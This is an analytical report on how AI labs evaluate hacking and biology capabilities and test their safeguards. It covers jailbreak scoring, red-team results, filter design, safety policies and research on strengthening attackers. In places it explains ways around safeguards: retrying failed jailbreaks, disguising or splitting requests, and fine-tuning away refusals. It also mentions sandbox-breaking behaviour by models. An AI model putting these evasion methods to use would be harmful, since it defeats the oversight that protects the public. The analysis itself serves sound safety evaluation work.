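OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna High later in September and, unlike for Astra, reports only automated hacking tests for them. On the whole, GPT-6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it broke one of the 22 Sandbox Bench targets. OpenAI seems to have used the automated scores to decide whether experts would spend days on a model. This saves scarce expertise, but it works only if the automated tests would reveal a Critical model. Astra is a positive control, and both Sandbox Bench and the fresh flaws separate it clearly from GPT-6 Sol. But it is only one control, and a model that was dangerous in some other way might not stand out on the same tests.

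### From the rating to the safeguards

Ordinary customers don't get all the ability that OpenAI measured. OpenAI's published scores for ExploitBench and the fresh flaws come from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, a programme that relaxes the model's refusals for vetted defenders. With this access, Astra completed 92% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit in a separate test, compared with 2.4% without it. Safeguard red-teamers had to find out whether an attacker could get the same help without the access.

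The capability results also changed which attackers OpenAI planned for. GPT-5.6 Sol had not beaten hardened targets, so OpenAI designed that model's safeguards partly to stop moderately skilled people with little money from attacking large numbers of poorly defended systems. OpenAI also planned for three catastrophic scenarios, including a large intrusion into the banking system. For Astra, it kept similar scenarios but assessed both well-resourced attackers and small groups, including attacks on hardened targets. It also considered attackers who take over a trusted user's account or spread a harmful project across several accounts, so that no single request looks alarming.

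OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests without adjustment. It argues in the GPT-5.6 card that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If the attacker needs a new jailbreak for each exchange, the model performs worse and the effort required rises exponentially.

The exponential part of the argument depends on what happens when a jailbreak fails. Suppose an attack takes 100 exchanges, each needing a jailbreak that works 90% of the time (both figures are invented). If one failure ends the attack, it succeeds with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If the attacker can try again after each failure, the attack takes about 111 attempts on average, which is hardly an obstacle. The argument is therefore much stronger if OpenAI notices failed attempts and restricts the account. OpenAI does restrict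 accounts that its monitors flag as risky, but an attacker can open new ones.

### Scoring a jailbreak

A jailbreak might produce a single forbidden paragraph or make the model help with an entire attack. OpenAI rates this severity in two stages. Testers first measure coverage gain, which is how much policy-violating help the jailbreak unlocks. If there is a gain, they measure capability degradation, which is how much of its ability the model loses when the jailbreak is in use.

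To measure how much hacking ability a jailbroken model loses, they run it on a small part of ExploitBench as a first screen, and then on the whole benchmark. For example, two jailbreaks could unlock the same kinds of request, but Astra could score 90% on ExploitBench with one and 5% with the other because the second makes it work through a cumbersome disguise. The first would be far more dangerous, although the two would look the same in a simple count of refusals.

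Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench when its refusals are relaxed, so the benchmark can no longer be used to distinguish it from a stronger model. It can still be used to measure how well a jailbreak works, because a lower score under a jailbreak shows how much capability the attacker loses to the jailbreak and the remaining safeguards.

ExploitBench has two weaknesses as a way to rate jailbreaks. Because its tasks are easy for Astra, and Astra may have memorized some of the answers, a jailbreak that badly damages the model's reasoning might hardly lower the score. The jailbreak would then seem more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. The more worrying weakness is that ExploitBench covers only exploits for one browser engine. A jailbreak that helped an attacker move through a company's network, but not write exploits, could score badly and so receive too low a rating.

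OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Without one, a lab might report no severe jailbreaks only because it defines "severe" more narrowly than its competitors do.

### What the red teams found

Testers first replayed known jailbreaks from earlier rounds against Astra and its safeguards, and OpenAI found no material regressions. None of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks or systematic variations on known attacks led to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. These regression tests let the lab reuse a red team's discoveries to evaluate every later model, but they can't reveal a new kind of attack.

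OpenAI tested Astra partly with held-out attackers, automated programs whose prompts it had kept out of the model's training. Half the prompts in a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks came from one such attacker. The automated attackers that adapted over several turns were also held out. Without this precaution, a good result might show only that Astra had learned to resist the particular attackers used in its training.

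Astra refused 91.5% of the fixed cyber prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because the attackers wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI also gives one figure for both halves of the set, so it isn't clear how much worse Astra did against the held-out attacker. In the live service, the 8.5% of prompts that Astra didn't refuse would still have had to get past the other safeguards.

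OpenAI also ran automated searches for new jailbreaks. It estimates that one part of this work used 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or about 23 years of continuous work for a single Nvidia A100 chip. For GPT-5.6 it had reported more than 700,000. The lower figure doesn't show that OpenAI tested Astra less, because it covers only part of the campaign and counts only the computing that Astra used while under attack, not what the attacking models used. OpenAI also says that its newer attackers get more out of the same computing. Neither total is much evidence of how strong the safeguards are, because OpenAI reports no positive control for the search.

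The searches found new jailbreaks. Some got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Its automated attackers had an advantage over outsiders because they could read the model's private reasoning and the internal rules that the safeguards enforce. OpenAI argues that this makes weaknesses easier to find in testing than in the real product, though outside attackers have longer to search.

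Four private red-teaming firms also attacked the safeguards. They had less access than OpenAI's red team but more than a customer, and could see which layer of protection had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met the severity criteria. They may still have found weaker ones, since a jailbreak counted only if it unlocked forbidden help and left enough of Astra's ability intact.

The published facts don't show whether the firms missed what OpenAI's own searches found. OpenAI doesn't say whether its own discoveries would have met the same criteria, or whether it had already blocked them when the firms began. It also doesn't say how long the firms worked or how many attacks they tried, so the chance that they would have found a severe jailbreak, if there was one, is unknown.

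### Irregular's disagreement about hardened targets

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive hacking skills, also ran its own evaluations of Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the FrontierCyber suite, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The challenges use current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra found several zero-days, including one that let it run code on the server of a widely used database system. But Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

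This looks like a contradiction of OpenAI's browser test. The two companies tested under quite different conditions, however:

| | OpenAI's expert tests | Irregular's FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | one browser and one operating system | 226 challenges on real software and hardware |
| Internet access | yes | no |
| Effort | up to 64 subagents, 41 hours on the browser and under 12 on the operating system | not published |
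| Meaning of "hardened" | official release of the browser, and a "hardened configuration" of the operating system | no published definition of "fully hardened" |
| Result | working exploits for both | 86 solved, but none on fully hardened targets |

Effort alone could explain the difference. If all 64 subagents worked the whole time, 41 hours would amount to more than 2,600 hours of work. Irregular would have had trouble devoting that much work to each of 226 challenges. Many attackers couldn't afford it either, though a state or a large criminal group probably could.

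The targets also differed, and OpenAI's test was harder in one respect. Irregular also broke into the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but it had switched off the browser's content sandbox, and it notes that a real attacker would need a further exploit to escape the sandbox. OpenAI reports that Astra did escape it on the official release.

"Hardened" can mean several things. Lee and Brumley call V8 hardened when the protections that ship in ordinary browsers are switched on. OpenAI points out that this setup isn't a complete browser, so a model could do well on ExploitBench and still fail against a complete one. In a company's network, hardening also depends on the owner's precautions, such as restricting accounts and watching for intruders. Neither OpenAI nor Irregular describes its targets in enough detail to compare how hardened they are.

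Irregular sorts its challenges by predicted difficulty, but the labels evidently don't predict very well what a model will find difficult. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges. If each is treated as an independent trial with the same chance of success, seven failures are still compatible with a success rate as high as 35%.

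A single working exploit on an official release is enough to support OpenAI's claim about what Astra can do, despite its failures in Irregular's tests. Those failures do suggest that Astra doesn't routinely succeed against the best-defended targets, at least with the effort Irregular allowed. OpenAI's result is the better guide for a defender worried about a wealthy and patient attacker, while Irregular's may be closer to what a smaller group would get.

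Irregular found that one skill, evasion, had barely improved, with Astra succeeding in 52% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%. Both companies' headline results are about breaking in, but an attacker who wants to shut down a power grid or rob a bank may also have to stay unnoticed for weeks. In July, OpenAI said one thing still holding such attackers back was the skill and resources needed to finish an operation while evading defences.

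### What outsiders can check

OpenAI ran most of these tests, set the threshold, chose the targets and decided what to publish. It had reason to avoid a Critical rating, which brought delays and tighter restrictions. But the rating also advertised Astra as OpenAI's most capable model at hacking, so readers can't simply treat it as an admission against the company's interest.

OpenAI's reports of successful attacks are easier to trust than its reports of failed ones. When Astra exploits a browser, the browser's maker can run the exploit to see whether it works. There is no such check for the finding that four firms found no severe jailbreak. OpenAI keeps some details in the full Safeguards Report private because they could help attackers.

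The Astra card doesn't report any attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol on the same browser and operating system with 64 subagents and the same amount of time, so some of Astra's success may come from a more generous setup. The card also lacks a human baseline, so people outside OpenAI can't judge how much time or skill the model would save an experienced attacker.

Outside testers can supply some of what is missing, and their numbers sometimes differ from the company's. In OpenAI's tests of biology refusals, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests and 97% of those with both harmful and legitimate uses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it thought the model should refuse. Both figures could be right, because the requests and scoring differed, but the gap shows how much a safeguard score depends on who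 chooses the requests. Some outside testers also had very little time. Apollo Research had three days for its tests, which looked for deception and sabotage rather than hacking skill.

OpenAI has withheld the names and exact configurations of the browser and the operating system because some users may not yet have installed the fixes. The maintainers have received Astra's findings, so they can confirm whether the flaws were real and which protections Astra had to defeat. If they publish their own accounts after the fixes are widely installed, outsiders can judge how hardened the targets were.

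## Testing and retesting in company documents, safety policies and law

OpenAI relaxes Astra's refusals for vetted defenders. Anthropic goes further and sells its most capable models in two versions, Claude Fable for the public and Claude Mythos for organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newest pair, released on 9 November, as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

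### Why Anthropic tests one model in two versions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, gives hacking scores only for Mythos, with its safeguards off. It leaves out Fable because of how Fable's filters work. These scores show what the model can do, but measuring what a member of the public can get from it would require tests of Fable.

A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all of Fable's traffic and sends anything that looks related to hacking to a second AI model. That model uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead. The filters fired consistently in all of Anthropic's hacking tests, so Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable gives an attacker no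 more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does.

That is true of an attacker whose requests are as open as a benchmark's. A real attacker will disguise the request or split it into innocent-looking pieces. The attacker gets Opus 4.8 if this fails and something close to Mythos if it works, though the disguise may reduce performance. So Fable's value to an attacker depends mostly on how often disguises work, which only safeguard red-teaming can measure.

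The Mythos scores may also be too low. Switching off the filters doesn't undo refusal training, and Mythos 5.1 still refuses some malicious coding requests, so some of its failures may have been refusals.

Scores also depend on elicitation, or how testers draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic ran the model ten times on each of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws. In half the runs, a program told the model to keep trying whenever it gave up early. This simple prompt raised the average from 11.80 to 12.61 of the 16 steps. Anthropic used the benchmark's standard tools rather than tools built for Claude. This makes models easier to compare, but an attacker would use whatever works best.

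In biology, Anthropic also has people work with the model. The blogger thezvi quotes the results for Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Each of the 32 participants worked on a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 27 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

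These numbers are estimates and opinions, and an uplift trial with a comparison group would be stronger evidence. One advantage of the exercise over the hacking benchmarks is that it includes the attacker's own skill. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons concerns a well-funded team with recent PhDs, and a team of experts is a fair stand-in for that. But the teams reported serious practical problems, some of which may have come from Anthropic's products and tools rather than the model, so a group that built better tools might get further.

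### How scores and attacks feed each other

Anthropic sorts hacking ability into two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to keep its access to a network. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1. The model hadn't crossed a threshold, but Anthropic thought its scores high enough to justify extra filters on the public version, and accepted more false alarms in exchange for a wider safety margin.

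Red-teaming affects the filters more directly. Anthropic began with a collection of forbidden hacking exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about. It then repeatedly added attacks generated by its automated red team. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out by itself, because those make widespread abuse possible. Because the filters were trained on these attacks, a fair test requires held-out attackers like those OpenAI used on Astra.

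Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself but also uses outsiders to test safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, lists robustness testing by AISI, Anthropic's own red team and other external testers, and through a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses). AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind the 5.2 pair before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

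Outside testers don't always get the model that customers get. Anthropic gives them versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one released, as thezvi notes. Testing a stronger version is a reasonable way to look for an upper bound, since a reassuring result should also hold for the weaker version, though a worrying one might not.

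Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). That is about a week's work for 25 people, or ten hours each for Redwood Research's hypothetical team of 100 contractors. The figure would be more informative alongside a positive control, such as the time the same testers take to break a filter with a known weakness.

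For Fable 5.1, Anthropic instead reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This is a different standard, so the two results don't show whether the filters became stronger between June and September.

Anthropic has also changed what the filters are meant to block. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for flaws, but still blocks such searches in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. This is a sensible compromise, though attackers can read open-source code as easily as anyone else.

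Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer hacking requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before, according to Help Net Security. That could be true if the requests no longer blocked were harmless. Testers have to examine those requests and attack the new filters, because a drop in blocks could mean either fewer false alarms or more missed attacks. A change to the filters is therefore a good reason to repeat the safeguard tests, even if the model's weights stay the same.

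### Thresholds that leave room for judgement

Anthropic wrote in September that Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to Tier 2 but had not yet shown novel offensive capability. The tests it reported could hardly have settled whether the model had that capability. In one, the model produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials against an outdated version of Firefox, but it started from crashes that another Claude model had found, and the test left out the browser's process sandbox. Another test came closer to Tier 2. The model had to find flaws in up-to-date open-source software without hints, and it achieved the most serious grade of exploit on 17 targets. But all four hacking tests Anthropic reports concern flaws in individual programs, so even perfect scores wouldn't show that the model could run a complete operation against a company.

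Anthropic also kept Mythos 5.2 in Tier 1. Thezvi asks what results would have changed that decision and where the threshold will be next time.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced prespecified evaluations with a general duty to show that a model is far enough from a threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that predefined tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand. OpenAI's experience with Astra supports this, since OpenAI had to retire two saturated hacking tests just when it needed to decide on a rating. The disadvantage of Anthropic's approach is that the company decides what a result means after seeing it.

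In a test of political and social manipulation, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range associated with Tier 2 for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. OpenAI, by contrast, treated Astra as High in biology even though it suspected that two of the three tests Astra had passed were saturated.

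Anthropic's point about simulated people is good, because they may be easier to influence than real people. Saturation is a weaker reason to disregard a high score. A saturated test is uninformative about the threshold only if models known to be below it score just as high.

The companies have also handled uncertainty differently. In August, OpenAI tightened its controls because it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns a doubling of the rate of AI progress. When it released Mythos 5.2, it estimated progress at 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Thezvi points out that 32 of 100 recalculations of the estimate reached 2 or more, and argues that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed. The day after the release, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based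 on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

An estimate of 1.88 can't support the claim that the true value is below 2. For a threshold meant to trigger protections, OpenAI's approach in August seems better, because waiting for the best estimate to cross it means acting too late about half the time.

### What triggers a repeat test at Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company changed this to evaluations after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's initial training, whichever came first. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both produces a fourfold increase.

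Anthropic said the three-month interval made its teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. In a review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it finished one round of evaluations three days late and that the delay improved the elicitation. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

Testing more often can leave less time for each test. A rushed test with poor elicitation may already understate what attackers can do on the day it is finished. A thorough test starts out more accurate, but attackers have up to twice as long to improve before the next one. A lab could reduce the problem by running a quick set of known tests every few weeks and a thorough study twice a year.

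The same revision removed two numbers from the testing method, the 1% of computing power to be spent on elicitation and the sixfold buffer to be kept between a tested model and a dangerous one. If the buffer was measured in effective compute, it suited the fourfold trigger, because a model just outside the buffer could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. But Anthropic admitted that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence, and that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish it.

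Anthropic replaced these numbers with a requirement that testers match the effort it expected from potential adversaries and informally estimate how much future research would improve the model's results. This comes close to the upper bound on what attackers can do that a threshold needs. However, the requirement affected only how hard testers had to push a model, not when they had to retest it.

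Anthropic loosened another commitment in March 2025. It had promised to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It dropped that promise because dangerous abilities don't naturally come in discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The version in force from July, version 3.4, has neither the fourfold trigger nor the requirement to match adversaries' efforts. It is organised around Risk Reports, which assess the company's models together:

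| What happens | What Anthropic has to publish |
|---|---|
| three to six months pass | a new Risk Report |
| it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has analysed publicly | an analysis of that model's risks |
| it finds that a model in internal use could pose much greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research | an analysis within 30 days |
| attackers improve, or new evidence of misuse appears | nothing specified |

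A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If the next report appears six months later, the public assessment can be seven months old by then. The test results may be older still, because the policy requires evaluation results for each model but doesn't require Anthropic to repeat old tests with newer tools.

The policy also has no threshold for hacking. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Anthropic sets out its hacking tiers in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements.

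New releases have led to more testing than the policy requires. Anthropic published cards for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in June, September and November, 12 and then 10 weeks apart. But the tests focused on the new models. All three versions of Fable pass blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic uses that model's scores to represent what the public can get from Fable. Attackers have had since June or earlier to find better ways of using Opus 4.8, so it is a good model to retest.

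In plans published in 2024, Anthropic described quickly retraining the filters after a new jailbreak appeared and testing them against the new pattern. Its current policy also mentions bug bounties and threat intelligence (information about what attackers are doing) as ways to keep assessing jailbreaks. However, the policy doesn't require anyone to measure the model's capabilities again when an attacker builds a better scaffold.

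One of Anthropic's goals is to make its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined, once its models reach the threshold for automated research. Comparing the two groups could supply the success rate that red-team reports usually lack. If outsiders reported 20 jailbreaks and the internal team had already found 15 of them (both figures are invented), the team's success rate on jailbreaks of that kind would be about 75%. This estimate would probably be too high for jailbreaks used by criminals, who may keep their best methods secret rather than report them for a reward.

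Retesting also matters less if a bad result has few consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It still commits to delays in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model.

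### How other companies describe attackers

Nine of the twelve policies in METR's December 2025 survey, including those of Google DeepMind and Meta, covered when or how often to evaluate. The usual times were before deployment, during training and after deployment. All seven policies that promised full elicitation were among these nine. Magic and Naver had a schedule but no commitment to full elicitation, and Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA had neither.

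All twelve companies promised safeguards, but five did not commit to finding out the most their models could do. METR also found that two of the five, Magic and xAI, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks in their policies. A fixed score is a poor threshold if the company hasn't promised to bring out the model's full ability. METR's count includes Anthropic under a version of its policy that has since been replaced.

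Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it had no mitigations, so a test for that level has to measure what the model could do without them. Google DeepMind sets the levels by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determining the minimum abilities it would need to do so.

Meta also starts by listing catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. It then asks how much a model would help someone carry out each scenario. Meta commits to stopping development if a model reaches the critical level and the company can't reduce the risk.

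The policies describe biological attackers quite differently. The table uses the wording in METR's survey, except for Anthropic, where it uses the current policy:

| Company | Attacker | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | people with a basic technical background, for known weapons; a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, for new ones | for new weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
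| Google DeepMind | people or groups with low to medium resources | a world without generative AI |
| Meta | small groups of low or moderate skill; well-funded groups of high skill | what attackers could do without frontier AI |
| Microsoft | people with a science or engineering education; experts with a PhD | at the lowest level, publicly available information |

These definitions mostly cover the attacker's skill and money. None includes how long the attacker can keep trying or how good their scaffolds are. A degree is also a rough measure of skill. Two people with the same degree could belong to different technical tiers in Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, and a company that tested only with the less skilled person would underestimate what the other could do.

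Anthropic and OpenAI compare a model's help with what was available in a fixed year, so their thresholds get no harder to reach as attackers' other tools improve. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If attackers can already get similar help elsewhere, a new model adds less, and may look less dangerous by this measure even as attackers become more dangerous overall. Meta's measure is useful for deciding whether one release makes things worse, but it is a poor way to track how capable attackers are.

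### Laws that build on company policies

According to GovAI, company safety frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it. Under the provision METR quotes, the framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The company chooses the thresholds and is then legally bound by what it publishes. A company that listed better attack tools as a reason to reassess a threshold would have to reassess it when such tools appeared, but the provision doesn't require companies to list them.

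This gives companies a reason to be careful about what they promise. If a company commits to a precise trigger, such as a fourfold increase in effective compute, a regulator can easily tell whether it has violated that commitment. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Removing a trigger from the voluntary policy therefore doesn't by itself change what the company has promised regulators.

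The EU Code is more specific about thresholds. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, based on what models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. A signatory that used OpenAI's two cybersecurity levels as its tiers would have to define a higher one once one of its models was rated Critical, the top level. The requirement is close to Anthropic's earlier commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance, which it dropped in 2025. Anthropic's Tier 2 for hacking would meet the requirement as long as its models stay below that tier.

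Measure 4.1 requires a company to look ahead as its models improve. It doesn't require this when attackers get more out of an existing model, unless the company counts that as a change in the model's capability. OpenAI's view that a one-time test result is only a lower bound on capability would support counting it.

### What outside reviewers can establish

METR's survey shows whether a policy contains a commitment, but not whether, or how well, the company carries it out. The December 2025 scoring in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* went further by grading how well companies justify the claim that their elicitation matches that of likely attackers. But a framework's score on this may not reflect the quality of the tests. Reviewers need to see the prompts, tools, budgets and failed attempts to judge that.

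Anthropic's policy provides for external reviews with some of this access. Reviewers would receive a nearly unredacted Risk Report and publish their criticism of its evidence and reasoning. They must have experience in dangerous-capability evaluations and no financial interest in Anthropic. The policy requires a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's governing trust can also ask for one.

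Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it concludes that the model has crossed its threshold for automated research. It's unclear whether any model qualifies, because in its November filing the company declared the threshold met based on models it expects to build. About once a year, Anthropic also has a third party check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check doesn't cover whether the conclusions were right, so Anthropic could publish every report on time and pass even if all its tests were weaker than what attackers were already doing.

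## Experiments that strengthen the attacker and keep the model fixed

Researchers can measure how much a lab's test underestimates an attacker by testing a released model, then testing it again after giving the attacker more computing power, better tools or more skill. The results range from no measurable gain to a failure rate that rises from zero to more than 70%, and spending alone doesn't explain the difference.

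### What $36 of computing can add

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent without outside help. They put Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, in a public scaffold and gave it 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high school students. The agent solved 58% of the tasks on average, with one attempt at each and up to 20 rounds of commands.

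They then allowed themselves eight hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36, and compared five ways to spend it:

- trying each task again;
- allowing more rounds in each attempt;
- having the model revise its instructions after each failure;
- training the model on its own successes at a separate set of practice tasks;
- having the model redesign its scaffold and keeping the versions that did best in practice.

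The best result was more than 40% better than the baseline, which puts it above 81%. Revising the instructions worked better than trying again, because each attempt could use what went wrong in the last one.

Part of the gain comes from comparing the best of several attempts with a single attempt, and if a lab reports the best of several attempts, its results already include that part. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts per task when it tested o3, and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But neither company let the model revise its instructions, train on its successes or redesign its scaffold.

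Training the model for five passes over just 33 successful attempts improved its performance on tasks it hadn't seen. Ten passes made its solutions less varied, so repeated attempts helped less.

How much of this an attacker can use depends on the target. Someone with a copy of a program can attack it repeatedly from the same starting point, but a live login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. Against a target like that, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more computing. An attacker therefore gains much less from eight hours against a live network than against a downloaded program.

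### New tools for existing models

Scaffolds also improve when new models come out, because a new model can write tools for an old one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had five models each build a scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini and for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives the average accuracy of the two target models with each scaffold:

| Model that built the scaffold | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
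|---|---|---|
| none (baseline) | 48.8% | 76.1% |
| Grok | 56.3% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.0% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5% | 90.1% |

Opus's scaffold cut GPT-5.4-mini's failure rate from one half to about one in seven without any change to the model's weights. Gains were generally larger where the baseline was lower. The scaffold added 35 points for GPT-5.4-mini and only 16 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it eliminated a little over two thirds of the failures in both cases.

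Labs could use the same method to check whether an old result still holds. They would take a model they had cleared a year earlier, have their newest model write the scaffold, and rerun the dangerous-capability tests. This would take far less work than testing a new model from scratch, since the tasks and scoring already exist.

Labs couldn't skip the rerun by measuring a new scaffold's effect on one model and assuming it was the same for the rest. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares scaffolds on a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. Changing the scaffold moved the score of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, by more than 10 percentage points on the easiest questions, and most models showed wider gaps on harder ones. Some effects reversed between difficulty levels. Among Anthropic's models, the gap on the harder questions was larger for the more capable ones, so a lab that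 measured it on a cheaper model would underestimate it for its best model. The paper also cites Pimpale and colleagues, who found a gap of about 30 points for a single model.

### Larger token budgets

An attacker who can't write a better scaffold can still let the model work longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes hacking tests in which AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds, 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate in AISI's tests by about the same number of percentage points.

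An average attempt cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, while some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per attempt. At AISI's average price, an attack that works once in 50 attempts costs about $500 per success, which many criminals could afford. Testers spend more because they have to repeat many tasks many times to get reliable success rates.

A later AISI study, *More compute, more capability*, estimated how long a hacking task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, an average of about 57% for each doubling of the budget. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

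Small budgets have such a large effect because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these matter most for a threshold about whole operations.

AISI still had good reason to use the 2.5-million cap. Without it, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. A fixed cap also makes models easier to compare.

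Larger token budgets help more in some fields than in others. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. A hacking agent can run an exploit and see whether it works, but a model giving medical advice gets no such feedback. Wei and colleagues give the same reason for expecting hacking agents to improve through repetition.

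An attacker needs money, but no skill, to use a larger token budget. On its cyber ranges, AISI found gains of up to 59% when it increased the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau.

### Harmful training of an open-weight model

OpenAI tried a much more expensive improvement before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who knows machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

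They first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero without lowering its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. On a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts' baseline. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It also did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, on every internal biology test except one, where it was one point ahead.

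Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The released model's zero therefore reflected its safeguards, not its ability.

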